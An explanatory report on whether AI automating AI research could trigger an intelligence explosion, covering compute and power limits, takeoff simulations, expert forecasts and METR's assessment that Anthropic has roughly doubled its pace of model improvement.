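Electricity could limit the growth of computing sooner than money does. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment can roughly double that. The 2.9 million chips in the earlier example of an automated research workforce would then need about 4 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. A hundred times as many chips would need 400 gigawatts, and the United States generates roughly 500 on average. Computing capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year increases a hundredfold in less than four years. Electricity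 demand grows more slowly because chips also become more energy-efficient, but power plants and transmission lines can take many years to build.

Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about 11 per cent of the five firms' capital spending in 2026 alone, so opposition has slowed construction in some places but has not yet stopped the overall expansion.

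### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

Spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only while AI is a small part of it. If the five firms' capital spending kept growing at 49 per cent a year, it would reach $30 trillion, roughly the current annual output of the United States, in about nine years. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their revenue, it would reach that level in about four years. Neither can happen unless the economy becomes much larger.

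Windows on Theory argues that, in general, exponential growth in inputs gets exponentially harder to sustain and soon becomes impossible, though in November 2025 investment showed no sign of slowing. A speaker in Epoch AI's *ai in 2040* expects that within two years the growth of training compute will slow from about fivefold a year, and suspects that it already has. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, that AI research "runs out of GDP" because productivity grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments.

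The limit on spending growth could be several years away. The five firms' capital spending equals about 2.5 per cent of American output. If it could rise to 25 per cent, which would be extraordinary for one technology, growth of 49 per cent a year could continue for almost six years. After that, spending could grow no faster than the economy. A software explosion might happen before then, but a feedback loop that depends on building factories might not have time to start.

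The size of today's economy may limit spending on AI only temporarily, because AI could make the economy grow much faster. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because there aren't enough people to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, each new machine could add to output without an extra worker, and some of that output could pay for more machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

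Companies are investing as though AI will have large effects. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the capital spending planned for 2024 to 2027 makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a far smaller effect on the wider economy, with productivity rising by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The planned spending reflects what companies expect, and companies have been wrong about new technologies before.

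There is little sign so far that AI is enlarging the economy enough to finance its own growth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Another study suggests that consumers gain much more from chatbots than they pay for them, so official output figures may leave out part of AI's value, but this unpaid value provides no revenue to spend on chips.

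The economic loop currently works because AI companies attract a growing share of customers' and investors' money. That share can keep growing for years and pay for a great deal of computing power. But it has a limit, and the loop can continue past that point only if AI has substantially raised total economic output by then.

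## How large and how fast an acceleration the models predict

Duplicated work, harder problems and scarce computing power affect AI progress at once, so estimating the size of an acceleration requires a model that combines them. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which Forethought published in August 2025, combines them for the period after AI has taken over all AI research. It builds on Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model, which also covered hardware research, rising spending and partial automation. The newer simulation leaves these out to model software in more detail.

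The simulation starts when a company hands its AI research to the starting workforce described earlier, with 30 fast copies for each researcher. After that, the company gets no more computing power, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The simulation measures how many years of AI progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2024, fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to growth in computing power, so six years' worth of software progress alone counts as three years of AI progress.

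Four inputs determine the result.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra research labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the immediate gain from the new workforce. A simple production function suggests a 15-fold speed-up, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold and having them work 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Estimates based on researchers' opinions range from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

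Their median for r starts at 1.4, the estimate for computer vision. Five adjustments raise it to as much as 4 and then lower it to 1.2. The input p is the percentage by which software progress speeds up when research labour rises by 1 per cent. p is lower than λ because the extra researchers get no extra chips for experiments.

Effective limits are the point beyond which better software can't get more ability out of the same chips. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limits.

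### Two runs of the simulation

Software counts as having doubled when it has improved research as much as twice as many copies would. Davidson and Houlden assume that this recently took three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 shortens it to about 11 days. Each later doubling then follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With every input at its median, the exponent starts at 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the first. After 15 doublings, nearly five months in, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. At that point software is improving at about 11 times its old pace. Software doubles 35 times in the first year. An ordinary year of AI progress is eight doublings, so the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress.

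The second run changes only r, from 1.2 to 2.4. The second doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the first, and r stays above 1 for 51 doublings, which take less than four months. By the end of the year software has doubled 82 times, which is 10.3 years of progress and nearly all that the limits allow.

The following table shows the years of progress in the fastest one-year period when one other input is changed at a time. The figures are calculated from the published equations, with distances converted at eight doublings a year.

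| Change from the median inputs | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Effective limits 6 years away | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Effective limits 16 years away | 5.2 | 14.7 |

When r is slightly above 1, the initial speed-up matters most, because the feedback loop adds little before it fades. When r is high, the loop makes up for a slow start, and the distance to the limits matters most. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires a good initial speed-up and an r that isn't too low. Ten years of progress in one year also requires a high r and distant limits.

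Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, with each input drawn at random from its range. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years did. They round these figures to about 60 and 20 per cent and warn against trusting more than the first digit. In about 40 per cent of runs, three years of progress took four months or less. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

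For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. This time, a similar advance would start from systems that already match top human experts at AI research.

The details of the fastest runs are hard to believe. At the peak of the second run above, software doubles in less than five hours, which leaves no time to train a new model and find out whether it works. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the probabilities barely changed. But that variant lets training time keep halving as progress speeds up, whereas real training has steps that must happen in order, which limits how short it can get.

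In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually in the years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year is almost the same, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden suggest that this is because they gave the variant a higher r and more distant limits to match its earlier starting date.

### How far away the effective limits are

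Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits in two stages. They start with the gain from matching the efficiency of human learning. If the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, they estimate that this gain is a factor of 10,000, with a range from 100 to 1 million.

The second stage asks how much better than human learning could get. It multiplies a series of guesses:

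- training on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, 10 to 100,000 times
- a larger share of relevant data, 3 to 10 times
- better data, 3 to 300 times
- freedom from the brain's physical constraints, 3 to 100 times
- combining the best of human variation, 3 to 10 times
- better learning algorithms, 3 to 30 times
- better coordination between copies, 3 to 10 times

Together these total 4 to 14 factors of ten. The top of that range looks extreme to Davidson and Houlden, and some of the gains may overlap, so they reduce it to 10. The two stages together give 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

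Critics object that these ranges are much too narrow given how little anyone knows. The paper gives no reason why better data could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or three million times. Davidson got many of the figures by asking relevant experts to guess. The equations and thousands of simulated runs could easily make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Forethought says in the paper that the uncertainty about effective limits is especially large. Davidson has since conceded that a much wider range would be fair and would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. He reran the simulation with the top of the second-stage range raised from 10 to 16 factors of ten. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years hardly changed. This fits the table above, in which distant limits matter much more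 when r is high. This criticism therefore affects the estimate of about 60 per cent for three years of progress less than the estimate of about 20 per cent for ten years.

The ranges could also be wrong in the other direction. Forethought acknowledges that r might fall quickly while software is still far from its limits, for example if further improvements need experiments too large for a fixed supply of chips.

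The assumption about experiments may matter more than the limits. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at exactly 1, so research effort has no upper bound. By the end of the first year in the median run, the company has the equivalent of more than 30 billion times as much research labour as at the start, all sharing the same chips. Most of this increase is greater ability, counted as an equivalent number of extra copies. But if the elasticity were 0.83, with equal weights, research effort could never exceed 32 times its level before automation. The starting workforce alone would raise it about tenfold, leaving room for only another threefold increase. The random draws of the four inputs don't include this possibility, so the reported probabilities understate the uncertainty.

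### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case with a simpler calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the paper behind the GovAI summary discussed earlier. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks that current AI uses, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also an author, so the paper isn't independent support for his simulation.

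The argument begins with the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If an AI system uses half a million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand this workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

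They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, close to the recent pace, nine doublings take 17 months. By then AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

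Forethought's simulation begins with a sudden eightfold speed-up, but this calculation begins at today's pace and gets the entire tenfold increase from the feedback loop, so the result is very sensitive to λ. It also uses an r of 1.40, the value that Naam criticised. If λ is 0.6, near the middle of Ord's range for teams of AI agents, and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last. A tenfold increase in pace then takes about three years instead of a year and a half. Progress still accelerates, but companies and governments would have twice as long to notice and respond.

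Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. For two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for r includes values below 1, and for one of them it extends down to 0.38. As with Forethought's estimates, r could be lower with a fixed supply of chips, or higher if the data covered the later stages of training. Economists have tested the equation only on technologies that grow by a few per cent a year.

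The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The paper describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and reports no direct evidence on how much long training runs would delay progress. There are also no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Accounting for computing power could reverse the result, because Ho and Whitfill give it a weight that would bring the effective return to research below 1.

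Given these doubts, the paper concludes only that there is a coherent route to a software-driven explosion, and that this route fits the existing evidence. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim of a 60 per cent probability. The tenfold figure is best read as an illustration of what would happen if r stayed high and nothing else slowed progress.

### What researchers at AI companies expect

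Interviews don't require an equation, because researchers can draw on their own experience of what delays a project. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine the same starting workforce as in the simulation. In this scenario, computing power would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The table gives their estimates.

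| Researcher | Time that progress would normally take | Time with the AI workforce | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time, while researcher 4 expected it to shrink. This is much the same disagreement as whether r is above or below 1. Most of the five thought the main constraint was computing power for experiments. They disagreed about how much designing experiments better could help. One expected experiments to finish 10 to 15 per cent sooner, and another expected them to take a quarter to a half as long.

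Davidson and Houlden based their initial speed-up partly on these answers, so the answers' agreement with the simulation isn't separate evidence. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

A later study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also found that researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen. According to Lermen (2026), the interviews covered 25 leading researchers from companies and universities.

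### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when research will be automated and what will follow. One milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

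Later in 2026 the group moved its forecast dates for automation slightly earlier again but predicted a somewhat slower takeoff, because it added the time needed to train each new model. Davidson and Houlden are more cautious than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By their rough calculation, their simulation gives only a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median forecast.

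METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields. They asked whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

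These figures are compatible with Forethought's 60 per cent, which applies only once AI has automated all AI research. Someone who accepted that figure but saw a one-in-three chance of automation happening soon enough would arrive at 20 per cent. The events also differ, since METR's threefold pace has to last two years and can come partly from additional chips, while Forethought's has to last one year and come from software alone.

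The survey is small, and its forecasts are now more than a year old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a different panel's expectations of AI's impact had risen over the previous nine months. The first survey's forecasters might well give higher figures today, though underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't show that they underestimated acceleration.

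### Disagreement about when, and about what follows

Two people can give the same low probability of an early acceleration for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will be able to do the research by then, and the other may expect AI to do it but speed up progress very little. News about AI's abilities should change the first person's forecast much more than the second's.

METR's survey partly separates the two by also asking for forecasts on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. Much of the original gap between the groups therefore came from different expectations about AI's abilities. Even under this assumption, neither group thought a threefold acceleration likely. When the question instead assumed that a panel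 of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought an acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, has doubted both steps. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around the launch of GPT-5, he said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That objection is much weaker now, because AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. He also argued that automating research effort won't by itself bring enormous gains, because computing power is scarce too. Progress in AI programming does little to answer this second objection. Davidson told Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to a software intelligence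 explosion.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. In the median run of the simulation, software passes a tenfold improvement in training efficiency about ten weeks after full automation. If the simulation is roughly right about the early stages, the first few months after full automation would give strong evidence about which pair is correct.

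## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most of the forecasts in the previous section begin with a future company in which AI does all the research. Researchers can roughly measure how much AI speeds up research today. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

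According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's effort amounted to about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

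### A doubling of the pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Allowing for this uncertainty, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

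METR may also overstate the acceleration because it measures the change against March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. For example, if the company normally gains 15 points a year but gained only 12 a year in that period, a later gain of 23 points in a year would appear as a 1.9-fold acceleration, although it would be only about 1.5 times the normal pace.

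METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If that is right, progress from other sources must have become more than 1.9 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past AI progress to growing computing power. If the same was true at Anthropic and that half continued at its old pace, the other half had to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. It had to become 1.6 times as fast for an overall speedup of 1.3 times, and 5 times as fast for an overall speedup of 3 times.

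METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase and other causes for about 0.2. There is little public evidence for this estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

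The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect without doing research by itself. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding a single idea could once take up to two days, so some experiments were never run. Now that AI can write the code, researchers test many more ideas. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration so far has come mainly from people who work with AI. Most models of takeoff describe what happens after AI replaces those people.

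The index also covers only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more of its benchmarks. A company could double its pace on such tasks while its models improved much more slowly at choosing a research direction or judging an ambiguous result. This matters for the feedback loop because people still do much of that work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the index could exaggerate the real improvement.

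### What Anthropic kept confidential

Readers can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times as it learned more and isn't confident.

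Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy.

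Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could use a list of the methods that had worked best. But the company also benefits from controlling what the public learns about its pace. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

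When a company's safety policy depends on a threshold, the difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter even though it has no scientific importance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

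METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

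### Productivity, automation and progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A widely discussed report put the gain from an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, at fourfold.

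Even if these figures are all accurate, they are weak evidence of how fast the company's models improve. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for an experiment and then waits five days for the result. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes a sixth of a day, but the result still takes five days, so the whole experiment finishes only about 1.35 times as fast. The researcher can start other experiments in the meantime if there are enough chips and enough ideas worth testing.

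| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Individual productivity | About 12-fold in October, by staff's own estimate | Whether the extra work leads to better models |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26 per cent in August | How important that share of the work is |
| Company-wide progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 | How much of the change AI caused |

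People also find it hard to estimate their own productivity. Redwood Research suggests that a fourfold gain should mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely when Anthropic reported it. People who report a fourfold gain may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

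Gains in speed can also differ from gains in value. A programmer who builds 12 small tools in the time one used to take may have built 11 that weren't worth building before. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of people's work. It considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

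In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already said that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The Slack polls are even weaker evidence, since staff answered them with emoji. They may show that the newest models feel much more useful to staff than their predecessors, but the figure of 12 has little meaning as a measurement.

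Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, argues that the eightfold increase still implies a more than twofold gain in each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple case where coding makes up a third of a researcher's work, and that share stays the same as coding gets faster, the gain is the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa's conclusion is his personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

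Anthropic's automation index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under high-level supervision. That share rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the result depends partly on how Claude judges its own work.

A high share of automated work doesn't guarantee fast progress. If AI took over a quarter of the work at no cost and people moved to the rest, the same staff could do about a third more. The gain would be smaller if AI took over mostly routine work that had never delayed anything. Conversely, AI can make researchers much more productive as an excellent assistant, even if they still direct every project.

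thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the figures for early 2026 and August gives a similar date. But the first quarter of the work to be automated was presumably the easiest quarter, and the last will probably include the choice of research goals, at which Anthropic says Claude remains much weaker than people.

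The three quantities are at least compatible. In Forethought's simulation, a 1 per cent increase in research labour speeds up software progress by about 0.3 per cent when the supply of chips is fixed. If labour really increased 12-fold, software progress would then be about 2.1 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from training compute, total progress would be 1.6 times as fast, which is well within METR's range. Very large gains for individual researchers would therefore be expected to roughly double the company's pace.

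Anthropic had predicted that progress would double only after a productivity gain of about 40-fold. If METR is right, progress has already nearly doubled, though staff report less than a third of that productivity gain. Redwood Research's guess that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough now looks closer to correct.

### Steady progress in public and faster progress inside

Released models alone show much less of this acceleration. thezvi thinks the acceleration is real, but accepts that the public data could also mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration is clearer when METR includes models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. The newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from 1.7 in a document that accompanied the small model Haiku 5.5.

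METR calls three of these models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR dates each model from the day most employees could use it. This is the right date for studying the feedback loop because a model can help with research as soon as researchers have it, even if customers never do.

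If a company released every model three months after its staff got it, any internal acceleration would appear in the public trend three months late. A growing delay can hide an acceleration for longer. Suppose a company doubles its internal pace from 15 to 30 points a year, and over that year the delay before release grows from one month to seven. The public then sees only six months of the company's progress, or 15 points, so the public trend looks unchanged. The delay can't keep growing forever, so the public trend would eventually speed up unless the company stopped releasing its best models.

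Public progress can also stay steady when the fastest-improving company started from behind, because the trend in the industry's best score depends only on the leader. If the leader gains 15 points a year and a rival 10 points behind gains 25, the rival catches up after a year without changing the industry's trend. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so a large gain might mean only that it had caught up.

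Todd also suggested that the model's high score might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. METR's later findings make both explanations less likely, because several newer models fit the faster trend and the growth of training compute hadn't sped up. The findings are weaker evidence against the explanation that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Rivals have already found many of the methods that a company in second place needs, so its rate of progress can be a poor guide to how fast the leader could advance.

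### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that pace may not keep rising. The table uses illustrative figures to show four ways progress could continue after a year at twice the old pace of 15 points.

| What happens | Points gained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old pace | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A burst that fades as problems get harder | 30 | 24 | 20 |
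| A lasting change to a faster pace | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Continuing acceleration | 30 | 45 | 70 |

All four look the same after one year, and METR's faster period has lasted only about that long. The newer unreleased models make a single jump less likely than a lasting change. But the fading burst is a serious possibility, because Jones's equation predicts one if AI assistance raised research effort once and effort then returned to its usual growth.

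METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because of evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, according to the German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. thezvi goes further and argues that, by naive extrapolation, AI that fully automates its own improvement is less than a year away, with no clear obstacle in between. That conclusion depends on the pace continuing to rise, and the published data don't show whether it will.

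A rising pace wouldn't prove that the feedback loop sustains itself either, because outside inputs are still growing. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and the company hired more researchers. Testing the loop would require subtracting what these inputs contributed and checking whether the remaining progress still sped up.

### How strong the feedback loop is

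Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop's strength directly. They calculated that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Their other estimates give the same figure. Fifteen points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, so one point corresponds to an increase of about 15 per cent (ln 10 / 15 ≈ 0.15). With a return to research of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency, so also by about 15 per cent a point.

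They compare this with a reported fourfold gain in productivity over a rise of 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 16 gives about 9 per cent a point. On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Research effort would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, but the loop had not necessarily reached the threshold, because the figure describes a newer model that is probably more than 16 points ahead of the models that gave researchers little help. If the gain built up over 25 points, it amounts to about 10 per cent a point, hardly more than before. The most recent step looks stronger. Staff said their productivity had doubled since Mythos 5, and a doubling exceeds the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points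 higher than Mythos 5. This would matter if the polls were reliable.

The calculation also treats the whole gain in staff productivity as a gain in research effort, although research effort includes computing power. If staff account for a third of research spending and computing power for the rest, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold under the weighting that Cunningham and colleagues recommend. That is an increase of 3 per cent per point over 16 points, a fifth of what the loop requires.

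Ramez Naam was similarly sceptical in September 2026, arguing that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, that means each ECI point now adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The difference between Naam's estimate and the 9 per cent figure depends largely on how much of the reported productivity one believes and how much weight one gives to human work.

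METR's assessment, which appeared after Naam's article, can be used to check both estimates without the polls. If AI raised Anthropic's overall pace to about 1.7 times what it would have been otherwise, and half of progress comes from training compute, AI made the other half about 2.4 times as fast. With λ between 0.5 and 0.6, that speedup requires about four to six times as much research effort. Spread over 25 points, the increase in effort is 6 or 7 per cent a point, and over 16 points it is 9 to 11 per cent. Both ranges imply a stronger loop than Naam thought, though still not as strong as it needs to be.

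This check isn't precise enough to refute Naam. On the same assumptions, with 25 points of improvement, his estimate implies that AI has made overall progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who takes rapid takeoff seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But if METR's central estimate is right, Naam's range is too low. The return to research could also differ from 1. If it is 1.5, the loop needs only 10 per cent per point, which the upper end of the estimate from METR's figures would meet.

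Naam also relies on OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks, which he interprets as showing no improvement from one model to the next. If he is right, rising scores on public benchmarks may have little to do with the ability that drives the loop. OpenAI says its systems routinely finish tasks that take its staff days, but this doesn't rebut Naam's interpretation, because it describes what the systems can do and not how quickly they are improving.

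According to METR, AI helps research at Anthropic mainly by letting people test more ideas. This weakens the objection, because a model that writes experimental code faster and with fewer errors can increase the number of experiments without completing more research tasks by itself. Flat results at OpenAI are therefore compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. But they are evidence against the loop strengthening soon, because the share of research that AI can take over from people depends on its ability to complete research tasks by itself.

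## Whether faster AI research speeds up the rest of technology

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A company's models could get much better at such tasks without getting much better at developing drugs or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help it produce valuable things in the rest of the economy.

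The software feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms, needs only narrow capabilities. It can run even if the AI cannot do other work, such as interpreting blood tests. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency must keep producing large enough improvements in them.

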